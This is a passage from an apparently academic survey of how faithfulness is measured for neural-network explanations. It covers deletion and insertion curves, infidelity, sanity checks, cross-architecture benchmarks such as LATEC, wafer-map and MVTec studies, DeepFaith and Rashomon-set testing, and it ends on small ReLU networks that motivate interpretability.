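ConEx produces no heat maps for vision transformers. Elisha and colleagues regard locating concepts in these networks as an open problem because of this mixing. They say existing remedies often must be adapted to particular architectures, which would conflict with their "model-agnostic design principle". Yet the pipeline already has a separate procedure for each of the two families it supports. The concept vectors also fit transformers less well. Their similarity to new examples was 0.53 for the larger of the two transformers tested, compared with 0.68 for a ResNet50.

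Cluster paths need fewer changes because k-means can group any list of numbers, but the user still has to decide which list represents an input. Kroeger and Bindschaedler note that networks that read text or other sequences produce activations at many positions, so extending the method to them requires choosing which positions to cluster.

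## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Evaluators cannot measure how far an explanation of a neural network is from the truth, because they have no correct explanation to compare it with. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) point out in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that evaluators instead compute a proxy for this distance, and that the proxy also needs checking.

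Human judgements are a poor measure of faithfulness. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks, includes snippets of text that people marked as supporting each answer, which can be compared with a model's explanation. For images, the "pointing game" counts a heat map as right if its highest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Both comparisons measure plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an accurate map can fail such tests if, for example, the network recognises a car by the road beneath it.

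Most measures instead build on the deletion check. If a heat map ranks the coloured patch first, removing the patch should lower the dog score.

### Scores based on changing the input

Let s(x) be the model's score, usually a probability, for the class it chose on the original input x. The evaluator keeps tracking this class even if an altered input gets a different answer. Let R be the set of features that the explanation selects, such as the highlighted words. *ERASER* introduced two measures for this case, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as

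sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(without R)

Despite the name, low sufficiency is good, because it means that the selected words alone produce nearly the original score, while high comprehensiveness is good because it means that the remaining words do not. A feature attribution ranks all the words without selecting any, so the evaluator must also decide how many to count as selected. One option is to average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

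Deletion and insertion curves use the whole ranking. If S_k is the set of the k highest-scoring features, then

deletion = average of s(without S_k) over k

insertion = average of s(only S_k) over k

where k rises in equal steps from zero to all the features. Each average is roughly the area under a curve of the model's score against the share of features removed or restored. Suppose a photograph has three parts: the patch, the dog and some grass. Removing them in that order takes the dog score from 0.95 to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.35. If a map ranks the dog above the patch, the scores might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.49. Lower is better for deletion, so the map that ranks the patch first wins. For insertion, higher is better.

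In the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues set the removed pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can guess the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. In the insertion test, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph to avoid sharp edges that could look like a new object. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, which helps explain why RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion.

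Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests the size of the scores as well as their order:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here I is the amount subtracted from each feature, chosen at random from a set of changes the evaluator considers meaningful. The product φ · I is the fall in output predicted by the attribution scores φ, and the remaining term is the actual fall. A score of zero means the two always match.

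For the "not bad" model, whose output is 1 only if both words are present, no pair of word scores has an infidelity of zero. Removing either word lowers the output by 1, so each word would need a score of 1, but removing both also lowers it by 1, so the two scores would need to add up to 1. If the evaluator gives these three deletions equal weight, the Shapley values (1/2 for each word) have an infidelity of 0.17, and the best possible scores (2/3 for each word) have an infidelity of 0.11. The paper shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, so the evaluator's choice can determine in advance which method scores best.

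Evaluators can also check whether the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. But Sarpong and Commey note that methods with the completeness property, such as integrated gradients, pass this check automatically.

### Surrogates that match the network

A surrogate model makes predictions of its own, so an evaluator can compare them directly with the network's. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness in this case as the average error of the imitation over a chosen set of inputs. When the outputs are numbers, a common version is R-squared:

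agreement = 1 − [average of (f(x) − g(x))²] / [variance of f(x)]

where f is the network and g the surrogate. Agreement is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 if it does no better than always giving the network's average output.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can agree closely with a network yet reveal little about why the network predicts well. A small network predicted medical insurance costs with an R-squared of 0.87 against the true costs, while an ordinary linear model reached 0.78. Eshbaugh then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. Its agreement with the network was 0.92, but its R-squared against the true costs was only 0.67.

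Some of this follows from the design, because a linear surrogate cannot represent the non-linear patterns that gave the network its advantage over the linear model. These patterns can account for a small share of the network's output. The fall from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored both linear models on the same data by least squares, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. Differences between the fitting and scoring data are a more likely explanation, so the extra gap may not be a general property of surrogates.

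In a second experiment, on reliability, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The network's agreement with its linear surrogate was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth. In the middle group, the network's typical error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. In the richest tenth, the network's error rose to 0.93 and the surrogate's only to 0.84. Agreement therefore stayed about the same even though the network had become less accurate than the surrogate. A faithful surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes, so this is not a defect in the measure, but users would be wrong to take high agreement as a sign that the model is reliable.

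### The randomised-weights check

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps using a network with random weights as a control. They replaced the weights of one layer after another with random numbers, working backwards from the output, and recomputed the heat map each time. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

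Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The result for integrated gradients depended on which aspect of the maps was compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the split between pixels that counted for and against the answer broke down almost immediately.

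Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network. Its pictures looked strikingly like those from guided backpropagation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that methods that highlight edges gave "the answer we wanted to hear". They observe that people find edges meaningful, so maps of edges look right whatever the model is doing.

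The check became influential, and some researchers proposed discarding any method that failed it, but later work made that hard to defend. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the test pictures were partly responsible for the failures. When a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network's map may highlight it, so the trained and random maps look alike for reasons unrelated to the method. They paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in new pictures and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, therefore passed, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must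 depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the check rewards maps for changing when weights are randomized, so a method that drew random dots would score extremely well. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass. A faithful map should also stay partly the same. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot make the output depend on it, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank in both maps. When Binder and colleagues covered regions of photographs with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effects on the output better than plain or integrated gradients did, reversing the ranking from the 2018 check.

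Researchers still run the check but give its result less weight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. The result can depend on which similarity measure is used. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, randomising the last three layers of VGG16 left one method's ranking of pixels almost identical (a correlation of about 1.00), yet SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. The check is still useful as a control for catching maps that ignore the model, but it is a poor way to rank the other maps.

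### How the measures conflict

Suppose a model takes three features as input and outputs 1 when all are present. With feature 1 alone it outputs 0.9, and with feature 3 alone it outputs 0.2. Removing only feature 1 lowers the output to 0.9, and removing only feature 3 lowers it to 0.5. One explanation selects feature 1 and another selects feature 3.

| Selected feature | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
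|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Feature 3 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Feature 1 is the better explanation by sufficiency, but feature 3 is better by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. Feature 1 is nearly enough by itself to produce the output, but the other two features can replace it. Feature 3 does little by itself, but removing it halves the output.

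The example is unusual in that adding feature 2 to feature 1 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the conflict does not depend on this. They construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the output, and compare three attributions of the same prediction. The table rescales their figures so that the full output is 1.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
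|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. Attribution A has zero infidelity because the evaluator removes one feature at a time, and the score A gives each feature equals the resulting fall in output. But keeping only its top two features preserves just 5% of the output.

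### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), which responses count in the explanation's favour (the assessment rule), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation rule). They rewrite eight existing measures, including the five below, in terms of these choices.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation rule |
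|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall, counted against the explanation | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced by baseline values | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the replaced features' scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Fall in output | Only one comparison |
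| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | Fall in output, counted against the explanation | Only one comparison |
| Insertion | Growing sets of top-ranked features | Output reached | Average |

They argue that the measures differ because explanations are ambiguous. A highlighted word could mean that the model needed the word to produce its output, or that the word was enough on its own. Nobody can judge whether the highlight is accurate until someone specifies which meaning is intended. On this view, each measure defines faithfulness for a different meaning, and an evaluator has to justify the choice of measure by how people will use the explanation.

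This is persuasive for the measures in the table, but the framework only covers measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes tests that alter the model, such as ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features from the training data and retrains the network. Shanklin and colleagues also mention a rival idea, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses it to produce the output. None of their eight measures tests that, so they find agreement about what faithfulness means partly because of which measures they included.

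### Notices of credit refusal

Their case study is the notice that US law requires lenders to send to applicants they refuse credit, giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their position.

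In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to write such notices for complex models. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two predictions among the factors. The predictions are in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure always selects the notice with the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation. It therefore uses a faithfulness measure without stating it, and they can examine the choices built into that measure.

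A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approved it, so the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold. One method in the official interpretation likewise compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

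The way Shapley values treat interactions is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, both independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice listing the two largest contributions names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

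Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a single penalty of 4 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Knowing the explanation's purpose was enough to rule out some reference profiles here, but not to determine a complete measure.

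### Are faithfulness scores too unreliable to use?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that existing measures of faithfulness are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They trained decision trees, whose steps anyone can read, on pictures of simple shapes, and built an explanation of each prediction from the pixels the tree had checked. They reasoned that this explanation is correct, so it should get a perfect score on every measure.

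None of the measures gave perfect scores throughout. On black backgrounds, two measures based on correlation averaged 0.79 and 0.78 out of 1, and one based on removing regions averaged 0.22. Infidelity, for which 0 is the best score, ranged from 0 to 481. On textured backgrounds, the two correlation measures fell to 0.30 and 0.49. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar inputs, since blacking out pixels creates stranger pictures when the background isn't black.

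The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A tree's path shows which pixels it checked, but not how important each one was. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues assigned importance using a statistic from the tree's training, and other assignments would describe the same tree equally well. The "not bad" model is also a tree, with two questions, and no set of word scores for it reaches zero infidelity. So a measure may work as intended and still give an imperfect result, because separate scores cannot describe an interaction. The revised abstract of *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* fits this reading. The two correlation measures gave perfect scores on linear models, where features do not interact, but all the measures fell short on non-linear models. The score of 0.22 is even weaker evidence, because that measure averages the fall in output, and the output need not fall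 by 1 even when the explanation is correct.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found that a standard removal measure sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. They attribute this to the unnatural inputs that removal creates. To address it, they train the model further on inputs with random parts missing, then never remove more than this training covered when scoring explanations. To test their measure without a full set of correct explanations, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation method's output, so that they knew the right ranking in advance. Their measure recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did. However, it scores explanations on the retrained model, which may not behave exactly like the one in use.

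A lender that states its purpose and chooses a suitable reference profile can still err by querying the model about impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year credit history. Better measurement cannot settle whether a notice should name the factors that contributed to a refusal or those most worth correcting. Readers have reason to distrust a single faithfulness score when the paper doesn't say which question the score is meant to address. A score deserves more confidence if the paper states the question and someone has tested the measure on cases with known answers.

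To estimate how often the patch classifier will miss dogs that have no patch, an auditor can paint over the patch to match the surrounding background and report the share of photographs in which the answer changes. The average fall in the dog score would be less informative, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 can leave the answer unchanged. Running the same test on a classifier trained without patches would show how often the painting alone changes the answer.

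## Testing pipelines across architectures and datasets

A faithfulness score describes one method on one trained network, so calling a pipeline general requires evidence that the result holds for other networks and data.

Suppose a team scores an explanation method on a ResNet that sorts photographs and on a vision transformer that reads X-rays, and the second score is worse. Either the architecture or the X-rays could be the reason. To find out, the team has to train both architectures on both datasets and score the method on all four networks. It also has to train each network several times from different random starting weights. Otherwise it can't tell whether a gap between two architectures is larger than the gap between two training runs of the same one.

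Pipelines often pair each architecture with its own explanation method, such as Grad-CAM for a ResNet and attention rollout for a transformer. A difference in scores could then come from the network or the method. Running one query-only method in the same way on every network, as a common control, helps separate the two. Ranking the pixels at random gives a chance-level baseline. Researchers need several metrics because different measures of faithfulness conflict. They should also report failures, because omitting the networks a method could not handle makes it look more general than it is.

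### Three variants of one architecture

Chatterjee, Das and colleagues (2021) present *TorchEsegeta*, a pipeline that gathers more than 30 explanation methods from existing software libraries. They say it works on trained image models, including models for three-dimensional scans, "with little to no modification". Its main addition is support for segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of the whole picture. Attribution methods need a single number to explain, so the pipeline combines the network's pixel outputs into one number per class.

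The tests used three variants of U-Net, a convolutional network for segmentation, all trained to find blood vessels in brain scans. Only three methods received faithfulness scores. Guided backpropagation had the lowest (best) infidelity on every variant, but plain gradients ranked third on two variants and second on the other, so the ranking varied slightly even within one architecture. Chatterjee and colleagues did not try several of the pipeline's methods at all, and they left evaluation by clinicians, the intended users, for later.

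The results show that the software runs on U-Nets, but they provide no evidence about whether its maps will be faithful for transformers or other kinds of scan.

### 7,560 combinations

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built LATEC, a far larger benchmark with 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether an explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly) and three measure complexity (whether it concentrates on a few features). The data are images, three-dimensional medical volumes and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. For each kind of data, they paired each of three datasets with each of three architectures, one of them a transformer. Some methods run only on transformers and others do not run on point clouds, which leaves 378 pairings of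 a method with a trained network. Applying the 20 metrics to each pairing gives 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

The metrics use different units, so the benchmark compares rankings. Within one kind of data, the rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or architecture to another. A method that does well on a ResNet for retinal scans is therefore a sensible first choice for another network or for satellite photographs. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. On point clouds, however, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the midpoint.

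Layer-wise relevance propagation was one exception, as its rank differed between convolutional networks and transformers, especially on three-dimensional data. Klein and colleagues had to use different propagation rules for the two families, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the rules. Grad-CAM and related methods also varied between architectures, perhaps because the last layers of different networks represent different things. On transformers, these methods often produced empty maps unless adjusted.

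The rankings changed a great deal between kinds of data. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images (14.7 out of 17) and the best on point clouds (5.2 out of 14). Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for high-dimensional data, but they ran both methods on only ten altered copies of each input. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels had 196 squares to score, and ten outputs cannot determine 196 weights. The poor result on images therefore applies to LIME run with very few altered copies. LIME's success on point clouds is harder to explain, because there it had to score about a thousand points from ten copies. The faithfulness metrics may not separate good explanations from bad ones very well on such data.

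### How far the metrics disagreed

Klein and colleagues measured how much a method's rank varied from one metric to another. On medical volumes, the average standard deviation across faithfulness metrics was 3.1 and 3.4 places for the two convolutional networks, with 14 methods ranked, and 3.6 places for the transformer, with 17. Random ranks would give about 4.0 places for 14 methods and 4.9 for 17, so the metrics agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much.

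A statistical test checked whether the spread for each method was significantly smaller than a random one. For four methods on images, including occlusion, which covers one region at a time, this was true in only about 27% of cases, compared with the 10% or so that chance alone would produce at the threshold used. The 27% includes the complexity metrics, which almost always agreed with one another, so agreement about faithfulness was probably lower. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases about three other methods, including Kernel SHAP, which most metrics ranked near the bottom on images.

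Among the 17 methods tested on images, attention rollout ranked third on insertion, seventh on deletion and last on faithfulness correlation. A researcher who used only one of these metrics could therefore recommend rollout or reject it, depending on the metric.

A ranking also cannot show whether the top-ranked method is good. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that LATEC compares methods without establishing how faithful any of them is. LATEC includes no random maps for comparison, and it uses only one trained network for each pairing of architecture and dataset, so it does not measure how much the rankings would change after retraining.

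### Four architectures on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues included repeated training, a random ranking and a common control in their tests. They used maps of silicon wafers that mark each position as background, a working chip or a faulty chip. The networks had to sort these maps into nine classes, such as a ring of faults at the edge, a scratch or no defect pattern. Two of the networks were convolutional, a ResNet18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet121. The other two were transformers, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny, a small standard vision transformer.

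Jia and colleagues explained ViT-Tiny with attention rollout and the other three architectures with Grad-CAM. Their "native-readout hypothesis" was that rollout would score better because it uses the network's own attention, whereas Grad-CAM relies on gradients. They trained each architecture three times, with 198 test maps per run. One Swin run barely learned the task, which they reported, and they replaced it with a run from another seed.

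The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. The first column of scores averages three training runs, and the other columns use one run per network.

| Network and usual method | Usual method, pixels set to zero | Random ranking, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Usual method, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
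| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With pixels set to zero, rollout on ViT-Tiny scored far better than the other three pairs, and the order of the four pairs stayed the same across training runs. Rollout also had the best insertion score, at 0.693 against 0.480 to 0.534 for the others. The order did not change when Jia and colleagues used only the 140 maps that all four networks had classified correctly. This check matters because ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, with an average accuracy per class of 80%, compared with 90% for the convolutional networks, and a weaker network might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to explain.

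On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as the random ranking, which a comparison between networks would not have shown. It ran correctly on both but gave the user almost no information. The ResNet's heat maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class of wafer. Jia and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM as the natural choice for networks with a spatial feature map, such as these two.

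To find out whether rollout's advantage came from the network or the method, they also applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. It scored 0.492, again close to chance, so the network alone did not explain the advantage. Attention from only the last layer scored 0.367, so both using attention and tracing it through all the layers seem to have helped.

With RISE, all four networks scored about 0.1. The large gap between them almost disappeared, so most of it must have come from the explanation methods. RISE also beat rollout, which uses a network's own attention. However, RISE's scores may be low partly because RISE and this deletion test both set pixels to zero. Jia and colleagues did not repeat the RISE test with blurring.

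### Zero or blur

On a wafer map, zero stands for the background, so setting a faulty chip to zero erases it, while blurring replaces it with a mixture of its surroundings. Jia and colleagues found that when they deleted pixels by blurring, the two convolutional networks moved ahead of the two transformers. They suggest that rollout highlights small spots, which blurring can partly restore from neighbouring faults. Even a fully blurred map may still show a ring or a cluster, which would help explain why every score rose.

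The reversal is less certain than the original order. It comes from one training run per network, and the three worst scores under blurring differ by only 0.019. That is less than the 0.035 by which ViT-Tiny's scores varied between training runs when the deleted pixels were set to zero, so only the ResNet's lead is reasonably clear. There is also no random ranking under blurring to compare against, so it is unknown whether the ResNet's 0.559 is better than chance.

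Even so, the change in deletion score from 0.22 to 0.69 for the same rollout maps on the same trained network is too large to ignore. "Rollout has a deletion score of 0.22" is incomplete without the network and the perturbation. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a specific combination of model, method and perturbation, and they ask researchers to report all three with the heat map.

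Some perturbations are still more suitable than others. An engineer who wants to know whether the network relied on particular faults should remove those faults, but blurring removes them only partly, and setting them to zero leaves holes inside the wafer. Marking the faulty chips as working may be the most natural replacement, but the study did not try it.

### The same networks on photographs

Jia and colleagues then used MVTec AD, a dataset of 5,354 photographs in 15 categories of products and materials, including carpet, leather and transistors. All four networks had been trained on ImageNet before they were trained to separate good items from defective ones. The dataset includes labels for the pixels of each defect, so the researchers could also measure how well the heat maps overlapped with the defects, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

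| Network and usual method | Deletion, usual method | Deletion, RISE | Overlap with the defect, usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Rollout on ViT-Tiny now had the worst deletion score among the usual methods, and RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks tested with Grad-CAM. A control that had brought the networks' scores close together on wafer maps left them far apart here, and finer masks did not solve the problem.

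The task itself may be part of the reason. With RISE's maps, the three Grad-CAM networks kept classifying items as defective with high confidence, whether the test removed the top pixels first or showed only those pixels. A partly erased photograph may look damaged, so deletion would add evidence for "defective" while removing the original evidence. Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation. They point to differences in pretraining, and ViT-Tiny was also less accurate than the other networks, so the cause is still uncertain.

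ViT-Tiny's maps were the most plausible of the four because they overlapped best with the actual defects, and an inspector judging by eye would probably have preferred them. However, their poor deletion score made them the least faithful by this test.

The second dataset is weaker evidence than the first because it had only one training run per network. It still counts against a general form of the native-readout hypothesis, because its main prediction held on wafer maps with one perturbation but failed on the photographs.

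### An explainer trained on the metrics

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a second network, the explainer, to produce feature attributions. They describe their framework as "domain-free and model-agnostic" and test it on 12 tasks with images, text and tables.

For each task, the framework first runs existing methods, 14 for images and eight for text and tables. It removes near-duplicates and discards every explanation that falls below a threshold on any of ten faithfulness metrics. The explainer learns to imitate the rest. Training then shifts towards making the total score of any group of input parts correlate with the fall in the model's output when those parts are removed. Once trained, the explainer needs only the input. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, it took about 3 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 121 for LIME.

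Guo and colleagues ranked the methods on the same ten metrics and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith had the best average on ten tasks and tied for best on the other two, which both used news articles. They trained a separate explainer for each task, with its own settings, so the tests are evidence that the training recipe generalizes, but they do not show that one trained explainer works on several models.

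DeepFaith's scores are also circular, because the ten metrics were used to select its training examples and its second training goal is a form of faithfulness correlation. Training and testing on the same measure is fine when users care about the measure itself, as they do about a classifier's errors on new examples, but faithfulness metrics are only stand-ins for what users want to know. An explainer trained on them can learn how a network reacts to blanked-out regions that never occur in normal use. DeepFaith's results on new inputs show that it learned to do well on the metrics, but not whether its maps are more faithful than those of methods that never trained on them. The comparison also favoured DeepFaith because LIME and Kernel SHAP again had only ten altered copies per input.

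DeepFaith's results were more mixed than its average rank suggests. On retinal scans with a vision transformer, it came first on only one of the ten metrics, insertion. Kernel SHAP did better on deletion, scoring 0.314 against DeepFaith's 0.356. Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.479 on faithfulness correlation, while DeepFaith scored 0.217. A method that does fairly well on everything may be a good default, but a user with a specific question could do better with another one. Readers also can't check every task, because the detailed scores printed for ImageNet with a vision transformer are identical to those for retinal scans with a different network.

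Guo and colleagues argue theoretically that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics. Their argument assumes that some set of scores has the highest possible correlation for every series of removals. Such scores may not exist, as with the model for "not bad", which outputs 1 only if both words are present. Removing nothing, then "not", then both words lowers the output by 0, 1 and 1. Word scores match this pattern perfectly only if "bad" scores zero. Removing "bad" first gives the same pattern, but the scores then match only if "not" scores zero. Matching both series would require both words to score zero, so no useful pair of scores can do it.

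A fairer test would use something absent from training, such as a new perturbation or a classifier with a known shortcut like the coloured patch. The randomised-weights check would be unsuitable because a trained DeepFaith explainer no longer uses the model, so its maps would stay the same if someone replaced all the model's weights. For the same reason, an organisation that updates its model would have to retrain the explainer.

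### Equally accurate models

Many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested SHAP and LIME on groups of such models. Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs are related as they should be, which makes it useful when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a small change to the highest-scoring feature should move the prediction more than the same change to the lowest-scoring one.

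Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict the quality of red wines. They kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. The table shows the explanations' failure rates on four of the checks.

| Failure | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature does not move the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
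| Two models share a top feature, but their predictions move in opposite directions when it changes | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| A feature with a score near zero still affects the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The ratio between the top two scores does not match the ratio between their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Three of the four failures were more common on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues link this to the data's eleven correlated chemical measurements. Features with scores near zero caused slightly more failures on the house-price data. A developer who had tested SHAP only on house prices would have overestimated how reliably it ranks features for wine.

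A fifth check covered pairs of models with different top features. SHAP gave the two models different top features in 10–12% of pairs, but each model was rarely more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. The differences between the explanations were about as uninformative as random scores. LIME gave both models the same top feature in nearly every pair. The models may have relied on the same feature, or LIME may have missed differences between them.

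An explanation can fail a check without being wrong. SHAP's scores measure something other than how the output responds to a small change, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they need not reveal that response. The failures still matter to users who rely on the scores to tell them what would change the prediction.

The study also provides less evidence about neural networks than its starting pool suggests, because none of the neural networks in the pool was accurate enough to stay. All 16 remaining models for house prices and all 27 for wine were built from decision trees. The outputs of these models change in steps, so some small changes to a feature may have no effect.

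### Can rankings be stable and still reverse?

LATEC found that rankings mostly carried over, but the order in the wafer study reversed when the perturbation or the dataset changed. Much of this conflict arises because LATEC compared methods on the same network, while the wafer study mainly compared pairs of a network and a method.

LATEC also used only one way of removing features for each metric. On images, faithfulness correlation used black pixels, another metric used random values, and insertion started from a blurred copy. If the choice of removal method affects the ranking, the effect would appear in LATEC's results as disagreement between metrics, and LATEC found a lot of disagreement. Both methods in the wafer comparison were also among LATEC's exceptions. Grad-CAM's rank varied between architectures, and the metrics disagreed especially strongly about attention methods such as rollout.

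Rankings can also stay the same while the quality of explanations changes. In Spieker and colleagues' tests, LIME did at least as well as SHAP on most checks for both datasets, so their order barely changed. Yet LIME's failure rate on the first check rose from 6% to 20%, which a benchmark that reports only ranks would not show.

RISE beat Grad-CAM on the wafer maps but lost to it on the photographs, for the same three architectures. Going by LATEC, such a change in ranking between two image datasets should be unusual. However, Klein and colleagues limit their claim to data that are not too different, and these datasets differ in colour, size, number of classes and pretraining. If the software standardised the photographs' colours before deleting pixels, "zero" may also mean an average colour in them. LATEC did not include RISE, and the photographs had only one training run, so neither study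 can show which of these differences was responsible. Retraining LATEC's networks several times and repeating each metric with several kinds of perturbation could narrow this down.

Someone who moves a pipeline to a new network can use LATEC's rankings to decide which methods to try first. They should then score those methods again on the new network and data, using a random ranking as a baseline, because a method that ranked first in LATEC may do no better than chance in the new setting.

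## Why hidden layers might reveal what inputs and outputs do not

Tests of a network can cover only some of the inputs it will meet. People who want to read its hidden layers as well usually argue as follows:

1. Networks that compute their answers differently can give the same outputs on every input that anyone has tested.
2. These networks may behave differently on other inputs, or after further training.
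3. Reading how a network computes its answers can therefore tell us something that testing has not.

Very small networks are enough to prove the first two claims. The conclusion is less certain, because it assumes that a person looking at a hidden layer can work out what the network does with its contents.

### Three small networks

Each of these networks takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero.

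A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

C = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A has one hidden unit, and B and C have two each.

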